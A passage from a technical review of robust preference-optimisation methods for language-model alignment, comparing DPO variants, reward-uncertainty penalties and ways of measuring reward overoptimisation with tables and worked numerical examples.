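| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

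On clean data, whether DPO-PRO scores below plain DPO depends on the judge. Eurus scores DPO-PRO higher than plain DPO at the two smaller values of δ, but Eurus also produced the training labels, so its clean score is close to a measure of nominal reward. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used for labelling, scores DPO-PRO 0.5 points lower than plain DPO at the smallest δ and 3.4 points lower at the largest.

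DPO-PRO's benefits appear only at the highest noise level. Kim and colleagues write that it beats the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in their results both DPO and DrDPO do better than it at 30% noise.

The result at 60% also needs careful interpretation, because flipping more than half the labels reverses the majority preference. If 90% of a pair's labels should favour A, only 42% do after flipping, and every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With δ = 0.1, s is then at least 0.15, so the best margin is zero on every pair. The robust policy does better because it learns almost nothing from the misleading labels. The Eurus scores at 60% rise with δ, which fits this explanation. Comparing DPO-PRO with the model before preference training would test it, but Kim and colleagues do not include that model in these results.

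Another task came from public health. The nonprofit ARMMAN runs a phone-message programme for mothers, in which health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A language model had to turn an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function for allocating the calls. GPT-4o-mini compared the outcomes of each pair ten times to estimate q.

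| Method | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| DrDPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 35.3 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO scores 19.7 points below DPO on clean labels and 18.9 points above it on noisy ones. A developer would therefore need to think noise at this level more likely than not to choose DPO-PRO over DPO. But both robust methods also did much better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which is unexpected under the theory. Results may therefore vary a lot between single runs, and I would not read much into the exact size of either difference.

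### When users differ from the training data

Labels can be accurate but unrepresentative of users. If most annotators like detailed answers and most users want short ones, the policy will disappoint users even if every label is correct. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting an adversary change the distribution of whole comparisons, including prompts and responses.

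They measure the size of the change in two ways. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) limits how far the opponent can move the comparisons. Solving this exactly is too expensive, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

DPO loss + δ · √(average squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the comparison)

The gradient measures how sharply the loss changes when the comparison changes slightly, so the penalty favours policies whose preferences change smoothly. KL-based DPO (KLDPO) reweights the comparisons without altering them. A comparison with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/η), so the ones the policy currently fits worst count most. If a minority of annotators share the tastes of future users, their comparisons will tend to have high losses, and KLDPO will give them more weight.

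Mislabelled comparisons also have high losses. Suppose the policy has correctly learned a margin of 2 for the better response. A correct label then has a loss of 0.13 and a wrong one has a loss of 2.13, so at a temperature of η = 1 the wrong label gets 7.4 times the weight. Protecting against a change in users can therefore increase the damage from noise. Xu and colleagues used much lower temperatures in their leaderboard tests, from 0.005 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a difference of 0.5 in loss changes the weight by a factor of about 150, so the policy learns mostly from the highest-loss comparisons in each batch.

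Robustness may also require more data. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error of both robust methods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. These are upper bounds on the error, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would close the gap.

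In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation preferences matched the training preferences, but the robust methods did better after the shift. This is the expected tradeoff, but the paper shows it only in plots and doesn't give a number for how much worse the robust methods did on unshifted data.

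In another experiment, a reward model with many separate objectives supplied the labels. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, including some that had supplied the training labels. A robust method should not beat DPO on the training objective if both are well trained, so DPO had probably overfitted after four passes through the data. These results are also reported only in plots.

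The published scores come from a leaderboard of general tests, with no unshifted result for comparison. KLDPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.72–0.75 and its mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22–0.24, but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.34–0.36.

The DPO baseline looks weak. Jian and Yang trained the same model with plain DPO, using labels from the same reward model, and reached 75.4% on instructions and 19.5% on mathematics. Although their training data and procedure were not identical, much of KLDPO's gain at this size may reflect a poor DPO run. But at 3 billion parameters, KLDPO's instruction score of 74% also beats Jian and Yang's DPO result of 61.5%, so the weak baseline may not explain all of KLDPO's gains.

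### Total variation and the hardest comparisons

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025; ICML 2026 poster) uses total variation distance, which allows at most a share δ of the total weight to move from some comparisons to others. Suppose a batch has four comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, each with a weight of 0.25. With δ = 0.2, the worst case moves 0.2 of the weight from the easiest comparison to the hardest, which raises the average loss from 0.78 to 1.16. At δ = 1, all the weight goes to the hardest comparison.

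They trained Google's small Gemma 2B model on 400,000 comparisons. The table shows how accurate the trained policy's preferences were on data from the same source and on two other datasets.

| δ | Same source | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

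Nominal accuracy, measured on unshifted data, rises with δ, and the only clear drop is on HHH Alignment at δ = 1. A robust policy cannot beat the nominal optimum on the quantity that training optimises, but it can have higher test accuracy because DPO minimises average loss rather than the number of ranking errors, and because test data differ from training data. Giving more weight to hard comparisons can correct some rankings while lowering confidence in easy ones.

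The result may be specific to this setup. Mandal and colleagues applied the same uncertainty set to separate reward models trained on the same data. Those models' average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at δ = 0.2, then dropped to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1. They also evaluated DPO by how well it ranks existing responses, which doesn't measure the quality of the responses it generates.

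### Three kinds of change at once

The full version of TPO adds two more opponents to the penalty on the margin. One slightly changes the numerical representation of each prompt, to imitate users who word their requests differently. The other increases the weight of groups of comparisons on which the policy has a high loss. Each opponent has its own δ, so a developer who trusts the labels can protect against new prompts without also protecting against label errors.

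Jian and Yang built a test from a dataset of emotional text, using synthetic preferences and six groups of similar prompts and responses. They changed the groups' proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the reward function behind the labels. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the combined column applying all three changes:

| Method | Unshifted, average | Unshifted, worst group | Combined shift, average | Combined shift, worst group |
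|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| Full TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

This comparison gives the number missing from Xu and colleagues' plots. WDPO's average accuracy is 2.0 points lower than DPO's on unshifted data and 1.6 points higher under the combined shift. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, WDPO was less accurate in both conditions, by 1.2 points on unshifted data and 0.7 under the combined shift.

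Full TPO appears to sacrifice no nominal performance. It slightly raises unshifted accuracy, which is surprising because each of its parts alone lowers it by between 0.9 and 2.0 points. The parts might complement one another, or tuning and chance might explain some of the differences, and the table does not report variation between runs. Most of the benefit under shift comes from changing the prompts, which alone reaches 84.37%, within a point of the full method.

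The label penalty helped less than its theory might suggest. When only the preferences changed, it raised average accuracy from 82.93% to 83.28%, but it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points without that change. Jian and Yang also deliberately flipped training labels. When they flipped pairs at random, rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known flip rate, did best. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO did best at high flip rates. They plot these accuracies without reporting the numbers, so readers can't compare precisely how much accuracy the methods lose when no labels are flipped.

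### Thin coverage

A dataset can have accurate labels from the right users and still contain almost no information about some responses. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply pessimism to this problem. They give each response y its own margin of error δ(y), and let an opponent lower its reward by that amount. Because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so does the robust version:

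robust policy(y | x) ∝ DPO policy(y | x) · exp(−δ(y) / β)

A developer can therefore start from a trained DPO model and reduce the probability of poorly supported responses, instead of retraining from scratch.

Ahmed and colleagues set δ(y) by treating the responses to a prompt as points in a network, where the strength of the connection between two responses is the number of times they have been compared. A response with few or weak connections gets a large margin of error. If A and B have been compared 100 times, while C has been compared only once, with B, then C's margin of error is about twice that of A or B. The margins for A and B stay well above zero because the method measures each reward relative to the average of all three, and C makes that average uncertain.

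The earlier bread example shows how much this could help. Suppose the margins of error are 1 for the short, correct response A and the rambling response B, and 2 for the made-up response C. With β = 0.25, C's odds against A fall by a factor of 55:

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Nominal reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO at its ideal solution | 0.31, 0.01, 0.68 | 2.68 | 0.63 |
| After the pessimistic change | 0.95, 0.02, 0.04 | 2.02 | 1.91 |

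The policy loses 0.66 points of nominal reward and gains 1.28 points of true reward. If C's score of 3 had been correct, the same change would have lowered true reward by 0.66 points. Because coverage is thin, we cannot tell from the data which case holds.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that their margins contain the true rewards with high probability if comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. Language model datasets rarely meet this condition, because most contain one pair of responses per prompt and leave every other possible response unconnected.

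Their evidence is also thin. In a small gridworld, where an agent moves between squares and some actions are risky, they doubled the randomness of the environment. Robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke 73% fewer constraints. They report no result without the extra randomness, so the loss in nominal return, if any, is unknown.

For language models, they replaced the network with an ambiguity score based on the DPO model's own margin. Accuracy on the HH dialogue data stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 67%, and the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses widened slightly. The adjustment did no visible harm to rankings, but the test did not compare well-covered prompts with poorly covered ones, so it is not evidence that the adjustment protects against thin coverage.

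### When the preference model is wrong

All the methods so far keep the Bradley-Terry model, even though real preferences can violate it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) for this situation. VRPO uses an auxiliary model that predicts which response people will prefer, and which need not follow Bradley-Terry. The loss has three terms:

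loss on the real comparisons − auxiliary model's expected loss on the same pairs + auxiliary model's expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy

Developers can generate unlimited new pairs, so the last term has little sampling noise. The other two terms correct it using real labels. If the auxiliary model is wrong but the responses came from the reference policy, the two terms that use it cancel on average and leave the ordinary loss. If the auxiliary model is right but the responses came from a different policy, the first two terms cancel instead. Statisticians call this double robustness, because one of the two models can be wrong without biasing the result.

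According to the theory, VRPO has lower variance and a smaller gap to the best policy when the Bradley-Terry preference model is wrong, and no advantage when it is right. If the model is right, the labels on each pair balance out at the best policy, so it hardly matters which pairs the dataset contains. If it is wrong, some pairs always pull the policy one way and others pull it back, so the result depends on which pairs were collected, and VRPO removes much of that dependence.

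VRPO's robustness is narrower than its name suggests. It finds the best Bradley-Terry approximation more reliably, but if that approximation is poor, VRPO does not improve it. It also does not correct a bias that annotators share, since it still relies on their labels.

The reported results are strongest on the HH dialogue data, where responses from VRPO won 77% to 81% of comparisons with DPO. The gains in summarising Reddit posts were modest. To test the case where the preference model is correct, the paper uses IMDb film reviews and gives the results only as a figure. The theory predicts no improvement there, but without numbers it is hard to judge the practical downside of training an extra model and sampling from its predictions.

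### Annotators who disagree

When annotators want different things, some methods optimise for the group that the policy serves worst. Xu and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward function for each group and maximises the lowest reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes a DPO loss for each group and minimises the highest. Both lower average satisfaction. Suppose 90% of people value response A at 2 and B at 1, while the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. Always writing A gives an average of 1.8 but gives the minority 0. Always writing B gives everyone 1, which lowers the average by 0.8. Whether to accept that loss is a question of fairness that estimates of reward error can't settle.

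Loss is also an unreliable way to identify the worst-served group, because the lowest achievable loss is higher for groups whose members disagree more. Average loss can fall to 0.06 for a group whose members agree on 99% of comparisons, but no lower than 0.67 for a group whose members agree on only 60%. The second group will dominate training even when the policy already fits it as well as possible.

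Jian and Yang's group-only version of TPO reduces to this GRPO as a special case, and its results were mixed. On unshifted data, it lowered Qwen's average accuracy by 2.0 points and its worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 77.27%. With Llama, it raised average accuracy from 88.75% to 89.03% and worst-group accuracy from 86.19% to 87.02%. The groups in this test were clusters of similar text rather than people with conflicting preferences, so serving a real minority better could reduce average accuracy much more.

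## How strong should the robustness be?

Every robust method has a setting that controls how much training allows for errors in the reward estimate. This allowance grows with a lower weight λ on nominal reward, a larger variance coefficient c, a lower adversary temperature η or a larger uncertainty set δ. It is zero when λ is 1, c is 0, η is infinite or δ is 0.

A robustness strength that works well for one reward model can work badly for another, because some of the parameters that set it depend on the scale of the rewards. λ is a fraction, but η is in reward points and c is in inverse reward points. Depending on the method, δ can be a number of reward points, a distance between reward heads or a share of the training data. Yan and colleagues chose λ by training six policies and comparing them on benchmarks, which takes a full training run per value. Other researchers derive the strength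 from statistics, fix it with a formula, calibrate it on trusted scores or set it relative to each batch.

### Setting the size from data coverage

One can use statistical theory to choose δ so that the uncertainty set contains the true reward with a stated probability, such as 95%. Ono and colleagues describe a set that suits this approach, although SignCert-PO does not use it. As in AdvPO, only the weights in the reward model's head are uncertain. The errors in these weights are approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the sum of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · u·uᵀ over all comparisons, plus a small constant on the diagonal. For each comparison, u is the difference between the two responses' features and m is the difference between their scores.

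The factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when they differ by 3, so comparisons with a predictable winner add little information. H also uses differences between responses, so it avoids AdvPO's mistake of treating a weight as well known when the comparisons contain no information about it.

The set contains every error e for which eᵀHe ≤ δ². For 95% confidence, δ² must be the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight. The Pythia 1B reward model that Ono and colleagues used has 2,048 features, which gives a δ of 46.4.

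This is far too cautious. If z is a response's advantage divided by its standard deviation, SignCert-PO's weight becomes 1 − δ/z. An advantage 10 standard deviations from zero almost certainly has the right sign, yet its weight would be −3.6, and training would push hard in the wrong direction. An advantage only 1.64 standard deviations from zero would give 95% confidence in the sign for a single response. The set is much larger because it must cover errors in all 2,048 weights at once. A typical error has a total length of about 45 in these units, spread over 2,048 directions, but the set also allows an error of that length entirely in the most harmful direction.

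The same set also leaves out important errors, such as misleading features and biases that annotators share. Collecting more labels with these biases only shrinks the set around the wrong reward head.

Even a set of the right size can give a useless guarantee if the training data poorly cover responses that the best policy is likely to produce. Wang and colleagues assume that the average absolute reward error, weighted by how well the training data cover each response, is at most ε. They prove that the value-robust policy loses at most 2εC in true reward compared with the best policy within the permitted distance, where C is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of a response to that response's coverage.

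In the bread example, with the reference policy as the coverage distribution, ε is 0.06. The best policy always writes A, which the reference policy writes half the time, so C is 2 and the loss is at most 0.24. But C is always at least e raised to the KL divergence between the best policy and the coverage distribution. The most successful run in Wang and colleagues' experiment peaked at a KL of about 32. If the best policy is that far from the training data, C is at least about 80 trillion, and the bound allows almost any loss. The theorem also takes ε as given and provides no way to estimate it from the number of comparisons.

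### Tying the variance penalty to the KL coefficient

The default c = 1/(2β), from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, adjusts correctly when rewards are rescaled. If every reward becomes 10 times larger, β must also be 10 times larger to produce the same policy, which makes c 10 times smaller.

Putting the penalised reward into the exact solution of the KL objective shows how strongly the rule reacts to β. With m as the mean score of a response and v as its variance:

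policy ∝ π_ref · exp(m/β − v/(2β²))

Halving β doubles the influence of the mean and quadruples that of the variance. This makes some sense, since a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further towards overrated responses. But it also magnifies errors in v. For a response with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance penalty is 0.2 points at β = 0.1 and 2 points at β = 0.01. With five reward models, the typical error in v is about 71%, which is 1.4 points at β = 0.01. Optimisation would then favour responses whose variance was underestimated by chance. At β = 0, the setting in all of Wang and colleagues' runs, the formula gives an infinite c.

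The rule therefore needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that v matches the average squared error of the scores. Suppose responses with a reported variance of 1 have an average squared error of 4 because the reward models share mistakes. The rule then subtracts a quarter of what it should. A developer who tunes c by hand can compensate by making it four times larger, and *A Unifying Lens* suggests that hand-tuned values may already correct for this kind of miscalibration.

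To improve calibration, it recommends keeping graded preferences, because ordinary labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. It also recommends training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. These steps should make predictions on ordinary comparisons better calibrated, but they don't ensure that v is right on the unfamiliar responses a policy produces later in training.

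### Calibrating on trusted scores

Wang and colleagues propose measuring the error directly. Before training, the starting policy writes responses to a small set of pilot prompts, and both the proxy and the gold model score them. The total absolute difference between the scores for each prompt supplies a first estimate of δ. The budget then grows as the policy drifts:

δ = δ₀ + α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

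Here δ₀ comes from the pilot and α is a coefficient to tune. The formula is modeled on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, in which the limit on the average reward error rises in proportion to KL.

In the bread example, the average error is 0.06 under the reference policy, 0.22 after training at β = 1 and 2.05 after training at β = 0.25. The KL divergences of the two trained policies are 0.15 and 2.24, so with α = 1 the budgets would be 0.21 and 2.30, close to the actual errors. However, the KL divergences would be the same if C's score of 3 were correct and there were no error. The pilot could not have determined α either, because the starting policy produces C only 2% of the time.

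Wang and colleagues tested hard and soft versions of their bonus, with the budget δ either fixed at 40 for a group of 16 responses or growing with KL at α = 10. They report that the growing budget beat the fixed one, soft beat hard, and the soft version with a growing budget performed best. They show the comparison only as curves, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the budget.

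The experiment also does not separate the effect of the budget growing from the effect of it being larger. The fixed budgets that Wang and colleagues list are 10, 20 and 40. With KL measured over whole responses, as in the formula, the growing budget passes 40 at a KL of 4 and reaches about 320 at a KL of 32, so it may have won simply because it was larger. The chosen α was the largest of the five values they tried, and a larger one might do better. The runs with a growing budget also left out δ₀, so the pilot measurement was not used directly in the paper's best result.

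δ alone also doesn't show how strong the correction was. In the published formula for the soft bonus, an unlikely response's bonus shrinks with its share of the group's probability. With two equally scored responses, δ = 40 and the paper's smoothing setting, if one response is 99 times as likely as the other, the less likely one gets a bonus of 0.8 and the more likely one gets almost nothing. If one is a million times as likely, the less likely one's bonus falls below 0.0001. The probabilities of whole responses can easily differ by more than that, so the correction may often have been close to zero.

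### Distrusting a fixed share of each batch

SignCert-PO sets δ to the q-th quantile of the radii in the current batch, where a response's radius is how far the reward head must change to flip the sign of that response's advantage. Suppose ten responses have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. With q = 0.4, δ is about 0.4, so the response with the smallest radius gets a weight of −3 and the one with the largest gets a weight of 0.6.

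The rule needs no trusted data during training and does not depend on the scale of the rewards. δ changes from batch to batch while q stays fixed. Ono and colleagues write q with a time index, which suggests it could follow a schedule, but they describe none, and their sweep uses constant values from 0.1 to 0.5.

They repeated the sweep with reward models trained on different numbers of preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference. Dr.GRPO is the same training without the robust weights.

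| Policy and preference pairs | Dr.GRPO | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 116,000 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 30.1 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 53.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 580,000 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 49.6 |
| Pythia 1B, 1.2 million | 55.3 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 2.3 million | 64.1 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, 116,000 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
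| Qwen 1.5B, 580,000 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, 1.2 million | 94.3 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, 2.3 million | 95.3 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 94.9 |

No quantile is safe in every setting. With Pythia, q = 0.4 nearly triples the win rate on the smallest dataset but lowers it by 21 points on the largest. With Qwen on the smallest dataset, every quantile does worse than no robustness, and the gap grows with q. Only the rows with 116,000 pairs average several seeds, so some of the jumps in the other rows may be noise.

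Ono and colleagues attribute the drop at 2.3 million pairs to overfitting in the Pythia reward model. But protection against reward errors should help most when the reward model has overfitted, and here it made the policy worse at every setting.

Raising q generally kept the reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses, even where the policy got worse. With Pythia and 2.3 million pairs, moving from no robustness to q = 0.4 raised this accuracy from 59.8% to 69.2%, but the win rate fell from 64.1% to 43.0%. If the gold model measures quality accurately, the robust policy had lower true quality, not just lower proxy reward. A developer therefore cannot choose q by maximizing reward-model accuracy.

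### Does a good reward model still need robustness?

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with three proxies of different quality. On 5,000 held-out pairs, the small reward model from the main experiment agreed with the gold model 73.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 85.7% after. A larger model agreed 95.2% of the time.

Overoptimisation was strongest with the weakest proxy, where the methods' gold rewards also differed sharply. With the 85.7% proxy, used in the main experiment, the best regret-based version's peak gold reward was 0.16 points higher than GRPO's. With the strongest proxy, the methods performed similarly, including standard DRO, which had done very badly with the 85.7% proxy. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness is most valuable when the proxy is informative but imperfect.

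This seems reasonable, but the results for the weakest and strongest proxies are shown only in plots, so the gain at each level is unknown. The strongest proxy also has the same architecture as the gold model, so some of their agreement may come from shared errors.

The Qwen results support the same conclusion. With 580,000 pairs or more, plain Dr.GRPO wins at least 94% of comparisons. The best quantile raises the win rate by about 1.5 points, and q = 0.5 lowers it by up to 4. At this win rate, with 512 prompts, sampling noise alone would put the best of six equally good settings about 1.2 points above their average, so the gain is weak evidence of a benefit. When the reward estimate is good, light robustness seems to have little effect, while heavy robustness can still reduce quality.

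Ideally, a rule would become less conservative automatically as the reward model improves. A variance penalty does this if the variance v is calibrated, because v shrinks along with the errors. The KL-based budget grows with drift even if every score is right. At q = 0.4, the quantile rule would reverse 40% of the signs even for a perfect reward model, although most of the affected responses score close to the group average, which limits the damage.

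### If a better judge exists, why not train on it?

Choosing the strength by results requires a measure of quality that is better than the nominal reward. A developer with such a measure could use it to label more comparisons and improve the reward model, which would reduce the need for robustness. Wang and colleagues used their gold model in both ways, first to label the pairs used to fine-tune the proxy and then to score the runs from which they chose α and the other settings.

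The best reply is that a small trusted set may be enough to tune one number, though far too small to improve a reward model with a billion parameters. Suppose a developer tests k settings, each on the same n trusted prompts. By a standard inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured win rate lies within this distance of its true value:

√(log(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

The required number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so testing 60 settings instead of 6 takes 42% more prompts for the same margin. The formula does not include the size of the reward model.

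Ono and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between tuning q and collecting more preference pairs. With Pythia and 116,000 pairs, choosing q = 0.4 raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. Keeping plain Dr.GRPO and collecting another 464,000 pairs raised it to 63.3%. Comparing six quantiles on 512 evaluation prompts takes about 3,000 judgements per seed, plus six training runs. Used as training labels instead, those judgements would have enlarged the original dataset by less than 3%.

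A small set of prompts can only distinguish settings whose win rates differ widely. When two settings have win rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference at two standard errors takes about 200 prompts per setting, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 5,000. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. At q = 0.3, Pythia's win rate on the smallest dataset had a standard deviation of 9 points across three seeds.

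The trusted judges also have to score responses from each trained policy, because scores collected before training do not cover the responses a policy learns to produce during training. The best quantile in the table changes with the reward model, so a developer who improves the reward model has to tune the quantile again, using judgements that the new reward model was not trained on.

Neither paper tests how small the trusted set can be. Both rely on gold models that can score any number of responses, whereas careful human judgements are scarce. Tuning also cannot correct a bias that the trusted judges share with the original annotators. If both groups prefer padded answers, tuning will select a robustness strength that lets the policy pad its answers.

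## How is the tradeoff measured, and can the measurements be trusted?

The same two training runs can support opposite conclusions about a robust method, depending on which score researchers report. Nobody can observe the true reward, and every substitute for it is incomplete.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward against KL | Average gold score at each checkpoint, plotted against the policy's KL from its starting point | Gao and colleagues |
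| Peak gold reward | Highest point on that curve | Wang and colleagues |
| Final gold reward | Last point on that curve | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* |
| Gold–nominal gap | Gain in gold reward minus gain in nominal reward at the same checkpoint | Wang and colleagues |
| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a model or a person prefers the policy's response to a comparison response | Ono and colleagues |
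| Capability benchmark | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Yan and colleagues |
| Noise or shift score | Any of the above after corrupting the labels or changing the prompts or preferences | Kim and colleagues; Jian and Yang |

### One pair of runs, opposite rankings

Suppose a plain method and a robust method each train for 400 updates and are evaluated every 100 updates. The numbers are invented, and rewards are gains over the starting policy.

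| Updates | Plain: KL | Plain: nominal | Plain: gold | Robust: KL | Robust: nominal | Robust: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 16 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 25 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The plain method has the higher peak reward (1.2 against 1.0), and the robust method has the higher final reward (1.0 against 0.5). Comparing them at equal KL does not show which is better overall, because the robust policy leads by 0.1 at a KL of 4 and the plain policy leads by 0.2 at a KL of 9. Which method has the higher final reward also depends on the length of the run, since the plain method would win after 200 updates and tie after 300.

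Peak gold reward shows whether robustness reduces true quality when the developer stops training at the best moment. Here the reduction is 0.2. But finding that moment requires the gold reward, which a real developer does not have. Stopping the plain run one checkpoint too early gives a gold reward of 0.8, and one too late gives 1.0, so a small mistake removes its advantage. Final gold reward errs in the other direction, crediting a robust method with preventing damage that a reasonably careful developer would have avoided by stopping sooner.

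Measurement noise also inflates peaks. Wang and colleagues evaluate each run before training and after every 5 of its 300 updates, so each run's peak is the highest of 61 measurements. If the true gold reward is flat across ten checkpoints and each measurement has an independent error, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The inflation is larger for a method with a long plateau than for one with a sharp peak. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on half of the test prompts and reporting its score on the other half.

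Comparing policies at equal KL can also mislead. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy that reaches a given KL partway through training may not be the best one available at that KL, so they trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient until it roughly converged. KL values from different papers may not be comparable either. Wang and colleagues average the log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response, whereas *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* averages half the square of that log-ratio. A response with a log-ratio of 10 counts as 10 in the first average and 50 in the second.

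### What gaps and win rates leave out

A small gap between gold and nominal reward means little as evidence of real improvement until researchers put both scores in common units, because the two reward models score on different scales. In Wang and colleagues' results, the gap at the peak is −1.10 for the best regret-based method and −1.15 for PPO. If the gold model's scores were half as large, with every ranking unchanged, the gaps would be −1.82 and −1.75, and PPO would have the smaller one. A gold reward that falls while the nominal reward rises is a warning on any scale.

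Win rates avoid the problem of scale by ignoring how much better or worse a response is, but this can hide the rare, serious errors that robust methods are supposed to prevent. Suppose one policy improves 90% of its answers by 0.5 points but makes the other 10% worse by 6 points. Its win rate is 90%, although its average reward falls by 0.15. A cautious policy that wins 60% of comparisons by 0.5 points and loses 40% by 0.5 has a much lower win rate but raises the average reward by 0.1.

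The meaning of a win rate also depends on the comparison response. Ono and colleagues compare the policy's responses with human-written references, so a win rate of 50% means the policy matches a human writer. Eisenstein and colleagues compare them with the starting policy's responses, so the same win rate means fine-tuning has made no progress.

### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

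Training a policy is expensive, so developers often test the reward model alone, by checking how often it ranks the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the harder such tests, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best of the more than 100 models tested averages 84.1%.

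Malik and colleagues report that these scores correlate strongly with quality after best-of-n sampling, but they describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal for PPO. A reward model from a different model family than the policy can produce much worse results regardless of its score, so they warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring model. The difference between the two methods probably arises because best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model ranks responses that are more like those in the benchmark than the ones PPO eventually produces.

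*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of only returning a number.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Each reward model then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily in both runs. But the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, even though RRM-32B had scored slightly higher than the other reward model on two of the three benchmarks.

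This does not contradict Malik and colleagues' correlation, which covers models with a wide range of scores. A benchmark can separate poor reward models from good ones even if a 0.6-point difference on it is uninformative. *R-Align* makes this comparison with only one pair of judges and one policy, and part of Qwen3-14B's success may come from belonging to the same model family as the policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to better policies. The bread example shows how this can happen. The nominal reward ranks the correct responses A and B in the right order but puts the made-up response C above both. The reference policy rarely produces C, so the reward model correctly ranks 92% of that policy's pairs of different responses. After training with β = 0.25, C is common, and accuracy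 on the new policy's pairs is below 1%.

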